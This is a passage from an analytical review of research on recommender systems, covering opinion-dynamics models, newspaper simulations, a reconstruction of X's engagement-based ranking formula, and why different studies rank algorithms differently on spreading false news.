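Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018) modelled a single user in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* and found that personalised recommendations typically make the user's opinions more extreme. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the influence of other people.

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, extended this approach to a whole population, though its members still do not influence one another. At each step, a user's opinion becomes

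new opinion = a × starting opinion + c × current opinion + (1 − a − c) × recommendation

The recommender repeats the recommendation that has received the best response so far, which is the one that was closest to the user's opinion when it was made. It also makes a random recommendation at regular intervals.

The result is clearest in the extreme case where the recommender picks one random recommendation for each user at the start and repeats it forever. If users have no lasting attachment to their starting opinions (a = 0), each ends up at the position recommended to them. Suppose four users hold the opinions −2, −1, 1 and 2, and receive recommendations at 1, −2, 2 and −1. The population ends up with the same four opinions, but the individual users have moved by 3, 1, 1 and 3.

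A survey that compares only the overall distribution would show no change. If the opinion were belief in a false claim, the share of believers could stay constant while different people came to believe it. Researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly to detect this.

The exact match requires the recommendations to have the same distribution as the starting opinions; otherwise the population's opinions will visibly shift. It also requires users' starting opinions to lose their influence over time. With a = 0.1 and c = 0.7, the starting opinion keeps a third of the weight in the long run. If the starting opinions and the recommendations follow the same normal distribution, the spread of opinions with these values shrinks by about 25%, which a survey could detect.

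The extreme case also involves no personalisation, because the recommender never learns from the user's response. But Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated a recommender that tried something new every 1 to 21 steps. The largest individual changes still tended to occur where the population changed least, provided that users were only weakly attached to their starting opinions.

### How many groups can form?

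All the models so far put opinions on a single scale or treat them as separate items. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives each user an opinion between 0 and 1 on each of m topics. The recommender connects two users if the distance between their opinions is at most √m × (1 − ε), where ε is a similarity threshold between 0 and 1. Each user then adopts the average of their own opinion and those of the users they are connected to, and the recommender updates the connections.

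Eventually, users form groups that agree internally and have no contact with one another. With n users, the proof shows that the number of groups is at most the smaller of n and

(1/(1 − ε) + 1, rounded down)^m

A threshold of ε = 0.5 allows 3 groups with one topic, 9 with two and 27 with three. A stricter threshold of 0.8 allows 6, 36 and 216.

The printed theorem leaves out the exponent m, which the proof includes, and without it the limit on the number of groups is wrong. With two topics, ε = 0.5 and four users whose opinions are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the closest pairs are 1 apart, but the recommender connects only users within 0.71 of each other. The four users therefore form four groups, while the printed formula allows only three.

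The formula gives a maximum, and the actual number also depends on the starting opinions. Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 14 users and their ratings of three businesses on the review site Yelp. When users up to 0.9 apart could connect, everyone came to agree. With a limit of 0.4, they formed several groups. With a limit of 0.1, nobody's opinion moved, because different ratings were always more than 0.1 apart.

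A strict threshold tends to produce many small groups spread across the range of opinions, while a looser one can leave two large opposing groups, so more groups do not necessarily mean more polarisation.

The recommender can also measure similarity by cosine instead of distance. Cosine similarity ignores how strongly people feel, so it would treat users with the opinions (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4) as identical, although the second supports both positions four times as strongly.

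With either measure, users only average the opinions they see, so nobody can move beyond the most extreme initial opinion on a topic. A recommender in this model can preserve disagreement by keeping groups apart, but it cannot radicalise the population as a whole. That would require adding something like biased assimilation to the model.

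## Checks against real readers and a deployed ranking system

The mathematical models show what a recommender would do to people who follow a given rule. Records of what people read and share can help show which rules are realistic. Two research groups built simulations on newspaper readers' data in 2018, and Li and Gao did the same with posts from X in September 2026.

### Recommended articles on a Dutch newspaper's website

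Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, took 1,000 articles that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published in one week of September 2016. For each article, they worked out which three others each of seven selection methods would pick from a pool of 21,973 to show next to it. Two of the methods also used the reading histories of 500 randomly selected users.

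The researchers' main measure was topic distance. They used a text model to represent each article as a mix of 50 topics, then calculated how far each recommended article's mix was from that of the article on the page. They did the same for newspaper sections.

| | Topic distance | Section distance |
|---|---|---|
| User-based filtering | 116.0 | 0.37 |
| Random | 114.6 | 0.40 |
| Content-based, from the reader's history | 96.2 | 0.23 |
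| Popularity-based | 95.6 | 0.00 |
| Content-based, from the current article | 94.4 | 0.29 |
| Human editors | 91.3 | 0.10 |
| Collaborative filtering from the current article | 90.0 | 0.21 |

User-based filtering had the highest topic distance, and no algorithm did much worse than the editors. The differences were modest, with the top and bottom methods 26 points apart, while individual recommendations from the same method typically varied by 55 to 68 points around their average. Tone and political content hardly differed between methods.

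The method in last place recommends what other readers of the same article also read. It is a reduced form of item-based filtering that uses one article instead of the reader's whole history, so its recommendations stay close to that article. Its result does not contradict the 2019 simulation of a news site, in which full item-based filtering scored among the highest on diversity.

Topic distance also has a weakness as a test for filter bubbles. Suppose someone who reads almost nothing but football opens an article about pensions. Three recommended football articles would score well because they are far from the pensions article, even though they are what this person always reads. A second measure, the entropy of the sections, is less affected by this problem, and user-based filtering also scored highest on it, with 0.95 against 0.83 for random choice. Möller and colleagues did not test whether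 readers would have wanted the articles, so some of the variety may come from irrelevant recommendations.

The popularity method apparently picked the most popular articles within a section rather than showing everyone the same list, although the researchers describe it as overall popularity. Its section distance was exactly zero, which means that every article it recommended came from the same section as the article on the page.

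All these figures are for a single round of recommendations. The researchers warn that if the system learned from readers' choices, topics it seldom recommended would become rarer over time.

They did not study viewpoints or label any article as false. All the articles came from one quality newspaper, so they probably included very little false news for any algorithm to favour.

### Readers of a Japanese business newspaper

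Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, studied how people's reading changed over time, starting with 1,037 people who had joined the online service of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in May 2017. They grouped articles by how many readers they had in common, then calculated the entropy of each person's reading across these groups in two ten-day periods, five weeks apart.

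Average entropy fell 14%, from 0.718 to 0.619, although Nikkei had no personalised recommender at the time. About a third of the readers became more varied in what they read. Reading can therefore narrow without a recommender, and researchers who measured only the overall fall on a site with a recommender could easily blame the algorithm.

The researchers then simulated 45 days of reading. In most conditions, each user saw 100 articles a day. Fifty were the same for everyone, and the other 50 depended on the method. In another condition, users could choose from all 5,000 articles.

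| | Entropy of interests at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| User-based filtering | 3.63 | 2.80 |
| All articles shown | 3.63 | 2.54 |
| "No recommendation" | 3.63 | 1.50 |
| Content-based filtering | 3.63 | 1.21 |

The order matches the Dutch result, but the rule for updating interests itself causes some narrowing. Reading about a topic strengthened a user's interest more if that interest was already above average, so interest in favourite topics tended to grow under every method.

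The "no recommendation" condition is also less neutral than its name suggests. It took the 100 articles that best matched the user's interests from the newest 1,500 and showed 50 of them at random. Sonoda and colleagues meant this to represent people who look only at their favourite parts of a site, but it is in effect a content-based recommender with perfect knowledge of the user. This weakens their finding that user-based filtering preserves more variety than no recommendation. The comparison with showing all articles is fairer, and the difference there is only 0.26.

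The researchers consider the model valid because its users' interests narrowed, as the real readers' choices did. But the model probably narrows its users' interests much too quickly. They place the real Nikkei site between the two simulated conditions without a recommender, in which entropy fell by 30% and 59%, yet the real fall was 14% over about the same period. The comparison is rough because the simulated figures describe interests and the real one describes articles read.

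Later simulations partly support both 2018 results. User-based filtering also ended near the top for diversity on the 2019 simulated news site. In Liu and colleagues' 2021 simulation, content-based filtering gave politically extreme readers a narrower range of topics.

Like the Dutch study, the Nikkei simulation does not label news as true or false, so a user whose entropy fell to zero might be reading only accurate market reports. Content-based filtering narrowed interests the most in the Nikkei simulation, but it put the least false news in people's lists in the 2023 study by Pathak and colleagues.

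### How X scores a post

Both newspaper studies tested each method separately. X combines several methods and then ranks the results with a formula, much of which it made public in March 2023. Li and Gao describe the 2023 version as follows:

1. The system collects about 1,500 candidate posts for a user. Roughly half come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from sources based on communities of users and on the network of interactions.
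2. A simple model reduces this pool.
3. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it or replying.
4. A formula combines these probabilities into one score, which determines the order of the posts.

Their simplified version of the formula is

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 2.0 × P(quote) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like)

where P is the predicted probability of each reaction. X published the other three weights, but the 2.0 for quotes is the researchers' own assumption. They also left out some reactions that the real formula counted, including negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". That signal had a high weight in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, and it could have held back some false stories.

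The formula is a sum, so likes and reposts can make up for a low chance of replies. Suppose post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a quote, 30% of a repost and 60% of a like. Its score is 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.89. Post B has a 5% chance of a reply, 1% of a quote, 5% of a repost and 10% of a like, so it scores 0.80. Post A ranks higher although people are less than half as likely to reply to it. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility and argue that it helps misinformation, which people tend to pass on without much thought.

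With these weights, though, quick reactions alone can lift a post above weak competitors but seldom to the top when competitors are strong. A post certain to get a like and a repost but with no chance of a reply or quote would score 1.5. In one of their samples, the average post linking to a low-credibility source scored about 3.9, and roughly four fifths of that came from predicted replies.

X has since changed the system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 code, which used X's language model Grok in annotating, moderating and ranking posts. In 2026, X described a newer version in which a Grok-based model predicts the reactions, but the final score is still a weighted combination. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), reported that X published its working weights on 13 August.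 The weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0, and a quote now counts the same as a reply.

### Who gets replies?

Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking and tested it on 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled each post by the websites it linked to, so "low-credibility" describes the source, not the claim. Only 2.2% of posts had a label (0.82% low-credibility and 1.38% high-credibility).

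The researchers then compared posts from the two groups that had received the same total engagement.

| Average per post | Low-credibility | High-credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reply share of engagement | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The reply share leaves out likes. Including them would give shares of about 12% and 15%, based on the averages in the table. The difference would be much smaller, but its direction would still fit the researchers' argument.

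Among labelled original posts on X, low-credibility ones received on average a third as many views as high-credibility ones. The rebuilt system produced a similar ratio, 0.37 compared with the real 0.33. This is a stronger check than most of the earlier simulations offer, because the researchers did not use X's view counts to calibrate the model.

### Changing the formula

The researchers tried three formulas in which likes and reposts count for less when a post has little prospect of replies or quotes. The most effective one uses a threshold:

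slow part = 13.5 × P(reply) + 2.0 × P(quote)

new score = old score / (1 + e^((1 − slow part) / 0.5))

A post keeps half its score if its slow part is exactly 1, nearly all of it if the slow part is much higher, and little of it if the slow part is much lower. In the example, post A falls from 0.89 to 0.17 and post B from 0.80 to 0.28, so B now ranks first.

The simulation used 2,500 posts from each group and gave each post exposure in proportion to its score. The table shows how the difference between the groups (low-credibility average minus high-credibility average) changed from the original formula. A post with a median score gets about 101 exposures.

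| | Change in exposures per post | Change in reactions per post |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −37.83 | −8.64 |
| Slow part × (1 + quick part) | −16.14 | −3.79 |
| Penalty for a high ratio of quick to slow | −2.63 | −0.76 |
| Original formula, reply weight halved | +1.52 | +0.54 |

Li and Gao say the first three changes narrow the gap between the groups. But low-credibility posts already received less exposure, so a negative number means the gap widens. The exposure figures also depend on how each formula stretches the scores. With total exposure held constant, the threshold reduced the low-credibility share by 5.0% and raised the high-credibility share by 3.9%. These percentages imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% to about 42%.

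Changing the weights was much less effective than the threshold. Of 2,083 combinations, 74.3% helped low-credibility posts compared with the original weights, and only 1.0% achieved at least half of the threshold's effect. The best combination achieved 74.6% of that effect, but it counted only quotes. Among combinations that kept the ranking close to the original, the best achieved 24.3%. The weights from August 2026 made no significant difference (+0.8 exposures, standard error 0.71).

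One of these results fits poorly with the researchers' explanation. When they gave likes and reposts no weight, quick reactions could no longer make up for missing replies, yet this achieved only 6.9% of the threshold's effect. A similar threshold based on likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes had an effect 12.1 exposures smaller than the main threshold's, which suggests that it still achieved about two thirds of that effect.

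Much of the effect on exposure may therefore come from having any threshold at all. A threshold removes most of a low score but little of a high one, which shifts exposure towards posts that were already doing well, and these more often come from credible sources. Requiring replies does have some effect of its own, because the two versions moved different posts down the ranking. But these tests do not support the idea that quick reactions are the main reason for the difference in exposure.

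### How far the result holds

The researchers ran 46 variations of the comparison, and the effect had the same direction in all of them. With four ways of dividing reactions into quick and slow, the effect ranged from −24.8 to −9.4 exposures. Retraining the ranking model five times gave effects between −21.3 and −15.5.

Some variations, such as changing the number of simulated users from 25,000 to 100,000, test very little. The results were identical because each post's exposure depends only on its own score, and the simulation has no follower network through which posts spread. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In separate tests of the formulas' settings, the threshold's effect ranged from −7.67 to −2,188.7 exposures, depending on its height and steepness.

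Every variation assumed that exposure is proportional to score. A real feed shows the highest-ranked posts first, and many people never scroll far. The top 10% of posts were the same with and without the threshold, as were at least 98% of the top 20%. On X, the most-viewed 10% of the labelled original posts received 98.1% of the views, compared with 82.5% in the simulation. The threshold would therefore probably have less effect on X than the simulation suggests.

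The threshold also did not target false claims. When a language model rated the claims in 400 posts, the threshold moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. The result was similar for 851 posts with Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checks. The threshold therefore does not protect against false news as defined in this report, which concerns individual items. Li and Gao acknowledge this limit and suggest adding a text classifier that estimates whether a claim is misleading.

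Replies are also a doubtful sign of thought. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, who were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. An angry reply takes more effort than a like, but a formula that required replies could still reward posts for making people angry.

### Predicted engagement and raw popularity

X's formula uses predictions of how an individual user will react to a post. Past engagement helps X's model make these predictions, but the formula still differs from popularity-based recommendation, which counts everyone's past engagement and did worst in Jakobsen and colleagues' simulation.

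Suppose a celebrity's post has 50,000 likes and a friend's new post has none. A popularity-based recommender ranks the celebrity's post first for everyone. X's formula could rank the friend's post first for a user who often replies to that friend, and the celebrity's post first for someone else. Under X's formula, a false story with many shares therefore does not automatically reach the whole network, but a new one could reach receptive users before anyone has shared it, which ranking by raw popularity would not allow.

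The rebuilt model captures only part of this difference. It uses 18 facts about the author, the post and the time of posting, but none about the reader, so it gives a post the same score for everyone and forecasts only general popularity. It can't show whether X's personalisation creates echo chambers or puts false news in front of the people most likely to believe it.

The simpler simulations are also hard to apply to a platform that combines methods. On X, something like collaborative filtering may decide which posts enter the pool, but the ranking decides which of them people see. Suppose the pool has 1,500 posts, 2% of them false, and a user reads the top 30. The pool contains 30 false posts, so anywhere from none to all of the posts the user reads could be false. If a better collaborative filter halved the false share of the pool, the remaining 15 false posts could still fill half the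 user's feed.

Filters and later adjustments can change the result again, and outsiders cannot fully reconstruct them. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X did not release. For example, the code reduces the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow, multiplying them by 0.75 by default, but X can use a different number.

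Tests on the live platform avoid this problem because they include every component. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each controlled by a language model with a fixed personality. The algorithmic feed showed more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. It also showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts, the kind of personalised effect that the rebuilt model cannot produce. The main results concern toxicity and politics, so they do not show whether the feed favoured false news.

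An experiment with nearly 5,000 X users suggests that the algorithmic feed can also shift political opinions, in this case towards more conservative views, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out that such experiments have their own difficulty, because the recommender also influences the comparison group through the choices of everyone who uses it. For instance, someone with a chronological feed may see a false story because a friend found it in an algorithmic feed and reposted it.

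## Conditions that change which algorithm does worst

Popularity-based recommendation fills whole lists with false items in one study but recommends fewer false items than collaborative filtering in another. The ranking of item-based filtering varies almost as much between studies. Most of these disagreements come from differences in data, assumptions and measures, and basic algebra shows where to look for those differences.

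Take a pool of items and count how often the recommender shows each one. Label each item 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. Then

false share of recommendations − false share of pool = covariance of count and label / average count

The covariance is the average of count × label, minus the average count times the average label. Suppose the pool has 100 items, 10 of them false, and the recommender makes 1,000 recommendations, an average of 10 per item. If it shows each false item 15.8 times on average, the covariance is 1.58 − 10 × 0.1, or 0.58, and the ratio difference is +0.058. If it shows each false item 8.2 times on average, the covariance is 0.82 − 1, or −0.18, and the ratio difference is −0.018. Jakobsen and colleagues found these ratio differences for popularity-based and item-based recommendation, respectively.

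None of the recommenders uses the truth of an item as an input, so any covariance between falsehood and recommendation must come from something else that correlates with falsehood. For popularity-based recommenders, this is engagement. For user-based collaborative filtering, it is having neighbours who fall for false stories. For item-based filtering, it depends on whether false items were shared by the same people as the items a user has shared. For content-based filtering, it depends on whether false items have distinctive topics or wording.

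Chance can also produce a difference. If 40 of 400 items are false, as at the start of Jakobsen and colleagues' simulation, and the counts have a standard deviation equal to their mean, labelling 40 items false at random would typically produce a difference of about 0.015 in either direction. The −0.018 for item-based filtering is hardly larger, although averaging five runs and adding new items should reduce the effect of chance. Chance has a larger effect when a recommender concentrates on a few items. If everybody received the same fixed top ten, the typical difference would be about 0.09.

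### How common and how viral false items are

The ratio difference depends on how common false items are, even if the recommender's preference for them stays the same. If a recommender shows the average false item twice as often as the average true one, the difference is +0.01 in a pool that is 1% false, +0.08 at 10% and +0.17 at 50%. A fairer comparison between studies uses the preference itself:

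relative rate = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Here q is the false share of the recommendations and p is the false share of the pool. A value of 1 means the recommender picks false and true items at the same rate. The table shows the values calculated from the published figures of two studies.

| | Fernández, no control | Fernández, target 0.2 | Fernández, target 0.5 | Jakobsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
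| Popularity-based | 2–3 | Only false items | Only false items | 1.7 |
| User-based | 77 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Item-based | 18 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

(The first column assumes about 755 false items in a pool of a million, the number that the resampled data imply.)

In the 2021 Twitter replay by Fernández and colleagues, the share of false news in user-based lists rises from 5.4% with no control to 23.5% at a target of 0.5. Over the same range, the method's preference for false items falls from 77-fold to twofold, so the lists contain more false news mainly because the pool does. Item-based filtering goes from strongly favouring false items to slightly avoiding them, and ends with the same relative rate as in Jakobsen and colleagues' 2025 simulation.

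How badly popularity-based recommendation does depends mostly on whether false items are more viral than true ones. Jakobsen and colleagues gave false items a head start, and the resampling by Fernández and colleagues had a similar effect. In the 2023 data of Pathak and colleagues, false items were shared less than true ones, with an average of 35.5 shares against 40.1 on PolitiFact and 63.0 against 74.2 on HealthStory. This is consistent with the comparatively low proportion of false items in their popularity-based lists.

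False items get more than half of the shares on PolitiFact, but only because there are more of them. This weakens the explanation that popularity-based recommendation spreads false news so far there because false items get most of the shares and false stories generally get more retweets than true ones.

Average popularity is a rough guide, though, because a popularity-based recommender recommends only the top-ranked items. In the uncontrolled Twitter data, false items had about 6.7 sharers on average and neutral ones 1.1, yet hardly any false items reached the top ten. The sampling may have helped to keep them out, because Fernández and colleagues took at most 20 retweeters of each false tweet, which limits how popular a single hoax can look. The finding that popularity-based recommendation is nearly harmless may therefore be too favourable.

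Virality may also explain why advice on user-based filtering does not carry over from one dataset to another. Fernández and colleagues recommend small neighbourhoods because large ones make the method more like popularity-based recommendation. Pathak and colleagues used ten neighbours, the smallest number in the Twitter replay, and user-based filtering still recommended more false items than popularity did. If the most popular items are mostly true, moving away from popularity would not reduce false recommendations, and a larger neighbourhood might. Nobody has tested this on the PolitiFact data.

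Hornig and colleagues looked for features associated with misinformation in their 2024 replay of video recommendations. The neighbour methods, which had some of the best misinformation scores, recommended videos with fewer views and likes than most other algorithms did. Their videos were also shorter, mostly under 30 minutes. Popularity or length could therefore separate false videos from the rest in these data. But the researchers compared the videos that each algorithm recommended, and did not report whether videos that promote misinformation differ in popularity or length from those that debunk it.

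### Whether credulous users have similar tastes

User-based filtering can concentrate false news on the people most likely to spread it without recommending more of it overall. Suppose 100 users have each shared the same number of items. Half of what 20 credulous users have shared is false, and the other 80 have shared nothing false, so 10% of all shares are false. Each user gets ten recommendations that reflect what their neighbours have shared.

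If 20 of 100 users are credulous and credulity is unrelated to taste, everyone has a similar mix of neighbours and gets about one false item. If the credulous users all have similar tastes, their neighbours are other credulous users, so they get five false items each and everyone else gets none. Both cases produce 100 false recommendations, and the covariance is the same. But if credulous users share half of the false items they see and the others share none, the first case leads to 10 new shares of false news and the second to 50.

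A study that reports only an average for all users cannot distinguish these cases. Jakobsen and colleagues did not vary how strongly naivety correlates with taste, and Fernández and colleagues left mixed populations to future work.

Pathak and colleagues studied a mixed population, and the worst method on PolitiFact depended on which users' recommendations they examined. Collaborative filtering gave superspreaders more false items than content-based filtering did, but gave other users fewer. Content-based filtering follows users' histories less closely, so it spreads false news more evenly across users. Collaborative filtering therefore looks worse in the average for all users when the data contain a larger share of superspreaders.

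### How much sharing data there is

The studies differed widely in how much data their algorithms were trained on. The average user had shared 3.6% of the items on PolitiFact and 1.3% on HealthStory, compared with between 0.04% and 0.2% in the Twitter replay. The average item had 37 shares on PolitiFact and 71 on HealthStory, but only about one in the uncontrolled Twitter data.

The number of people who share an item could change how item-based filtering treats false news, because the cosine formula divides by the square root of that number. Suppose users A and B have both shared one item. B has also shared a false item, which has seven sharers including B, and a neutral item that nobody else has shared. Only B has shared both A's item and either of the other two, so the neutral item scores √7, or about 2.6, times as high as the false one. The division therefore lowers the scores of false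 items relative to other items in the sparse Twitter data, where false items tended to have more sharers.

On PolitiFact, the same division slightly favours false news. A false item with 35.5 sharers scores 1.06 times as high as a true item with 40.1, if both have the same number of sharers in common with A's item. A method that looks protective in a small, sparse dataset may lose this advantage in a denser one where false and true items are about equally popular.

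Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that more data had the opposite effect in their simulation and helped item-based filtering avoid false news. But other things also changed as the simulation ran, including the pool of items and the number of shares per item. They could have tested their explanation by hiding half of the shares from the recommender and comparing the results.

The Twitter replay cannot isolate the effect of any one condition because the resampling changed several at once. Raising the target from 0.2 to 0.5 made false items more common but also removed more than two thirds of the shares. Bellogín and Deldjoo (2021) describe a method that could separate such effects. In earlier work on accuracy, fairness and robustness, they drew 600 smaller datasets with different characteristics from an original one, then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic affected the results.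 Here, the characteristics could be the prevalence of false news, its virality and the amount of data.

### Which text features the recommender uses

Fernández and colleagues review research on Twitter that found some signs of low credibility a content-based recommender could detect. Credible tweets tend to be longer and include more links. Question marks and exclamation marks are more common in less credible tweets, which also often use first- and third-person pronouns.

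The content-based method of Pathak and colleagues would miss most of these signs. Before comparing articles, they removed common function words, which usually include pronouns, and reduced the remaining words to their stems. Splitting a text into words normally discards punctuation too. The remaining text mostly reflects an article's subject matter. LIWC, one of the text methods that Muñoz and colleagues tested in 2025, instead counts categories such as emotions and parts of speech, so it can respond to how a post is written.

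If false articles use different words from true ones, a content-based recommender should give people who have shared false articles more of the same, so distinctive wording would not necessarily reduce false news. The proportion of false articles in its recommendations would be similar to that in users' histories, whereas the method of Pathak and colleagues recommended a smaller proportion than users' histories contained.

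Article length could be one reason. Suppose a user's profile gives equal weight to 100 words. A long article that uses 25 of them has a cosine of 25/(10 × 5), or 0.5, with the profile, while a short article that uses only four has a cosine of 4/(10 × 2), or 0.2. The long article ranks higher even though every word in both articles matches the profile. If false articles in the data tend to be shorter, this alone could lower their share. This is only a possibility, because Pathak and colleagues did not report article lengths, but it would be easy to check.

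The large gap between LIWC and Word2Vec in Muñoz and colleagues' results also shows how much the choice of features can matter. A statistical test supports the claim that different algorithms produce different networks. But the researchers' explanation, that textual similarity helps users find narratives they already agree with, is an inference, because they did not change the features one at a time.

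### Which baseline and which outcome

Jakobsen and colleagues appear to disagree with Pathak and colleagues about item-based filtering partly because of the choice of baseline. Pathak and colleagues compared the method with popularity-based lists, but they also noted that random lists contained about as many false items as collaborative-filtering lists.

Compared with the pool, item-based filtering therefore did not clearly favour false news in their data. Its difference from the pool was also close to zero in Jakobsen and colleagues' simulation. The two studies do disagree about popularity-based lists, which contain less false news than random lists in one study and more in the other. That could be because false items are more viral in one study than in the other.

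A history baseline can reverse the verdict even within one study, as it did for item-based filtering in the Twitter replay.

The PolitiFact results showed that the choice between looking at lists and looking at networks matters just as much for popularity. The two measures also covered different items in those results, since the list counts include every false item, while the spread figures include only false items that were the latest thing somebody had shared. An algorithm could do well on one set and badly on the other.

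Muñoz and colleagues measured the shape of the network instead, and their ranking of the algorithms differs again. Random choice, the usual neutral baseline for the contents of a list, produced one of their most efficient disinformation networks.

### How simulated users choose

Any simulation that models more than the recommendation lists also needs a rule for what users do with them. The Twitter studies made very different assumptions, from every recipient sharing a false item to users being less likely to share items further down the list.

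In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested how much the rules for simulating users' choices matter. They used film ratings that 2,461 people gave between 2008 and 2010, with the first year as training data. For each of the next 24 months, a recommender offered every simulated user ten films, the user chose from them, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. They combined 14 choice rules with five recommenders and compared the simulated users with what the same people had actually watched and liked.

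Their main measure, preference alignment, compares the mix of genres in a user's simulated and real histories. A value of 1 means the mixes are identical. The table gives average preference alignment for four of the rules. RP3β follows random paths between users and items, and EASE is a linear model of how items relate to one another.

| Rule for choosing from the list | Random | Popularity-based | Item-based | RP3β | EASE |
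|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two films | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.858 |
| Two films at random | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Two most popular films | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Strong preference for the top | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

Random recommendation has the lowest alignment under three of these rules and the highest when users pick the two most popular films. The first three rows are the most comparable, because users choose two films a month in each. The differences are small, but changing the rule can matter more than changing the recommender. Alignment varies by at least 0.026 across the 14 rules for each recommender, but by at most 0.023 across the five recommenders under any one rule.

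The last row has the best average fit, but this may be partly because its users choose so few films. The chance of choosing a film is e^(−1.4 × rank), which is 25% for the first film and 6% for the second. If the choices are independent, users choose about eight films in two years, compared with 48 under the other three rules. Real users rated about two films a month. Each simulated user starts with a real history, and choosing so few films barely changes it. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of choices affects their measure.

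With item-based filtering, the rule that fitted best on average was the best fit for only 25.8% of users. The researchers therefore gave each user the rule that had fitted them best under item-based filtering, and tested this mixture with the other recommenders. Alignment rose from 0.873 to 0.878 for RP3β and from 0.868 to 0.870 for popularity, but did not improve for random recommendation. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each user's rule using the same two years of real behaviour that they then tried to match.

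The study has no false news and no user-based filtering, so it can't show which order of the algorithms is right for news. But the way users choose stories could change the result. Suppose a list of ten contains two false stories, ranked ninth and tenth, which are also the two most popular on the list. Users who take the top two share no false news, users who choose at random share 20% false news on average, and users who pick the two most popular share only false news. A recommender that ranks false stories low would therefore look safe if users choose by rank but dangerous if they choose by popularity.

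### The studies compared

In the table, "tested" means the researchers varied the factor, and "inferred" means the explanation fits the results but nobody isolated the factor. Each order lists the algorithms from most to least false news unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Condition | Resulting order | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández and colleagues, no control | False items rare, top items neutral | User-based, matrix factorisation, item-based, popularity, random | Popular items are mostly neutral: inferred |
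| Fernández and colleagues, target 0.2 | Most widely shared items false | Popularity, matrix factorisation, user-based, item-based, random | Effect of neighbourhood size: tested. Similarity to popularity as the reason: inferred |
| Pathak and colleagues, lists | False items shared slightly less than true ones | Collaborative filtering and random, then popularity, trust-network and content-based | Content matching: inferred |
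| Pathak and colleagues, PolitiFact network | Every recipient shares the item | Popularity, trust-network, matrix factorisation, user-based, item-based, content-based (threshold model) | Number of seed users: inferred |
| Hornig and colleagues | More debunking than promoting videos | Worst to best score: plain matrix factorisation and random, popularity, neighbour methods | Views and length: inferred |
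| Jakobsen and colleagues | False items start with more engagement | Popularity, random, user-based, item-based, content-based (infection rate) | Virality, naive neighbours and growing data: inferred |
| Muñoz and colleagues | Links among disinformation accounts | Most to least efficient of four methods: user-based, random, Word2Vec, LIWC | Difference between networks: tested. Textual similarity as the reason: inferred |
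| Ungruh and colleagues | Films, no false news | Random goes from lowest to highest alignment | Choice rule: tested |
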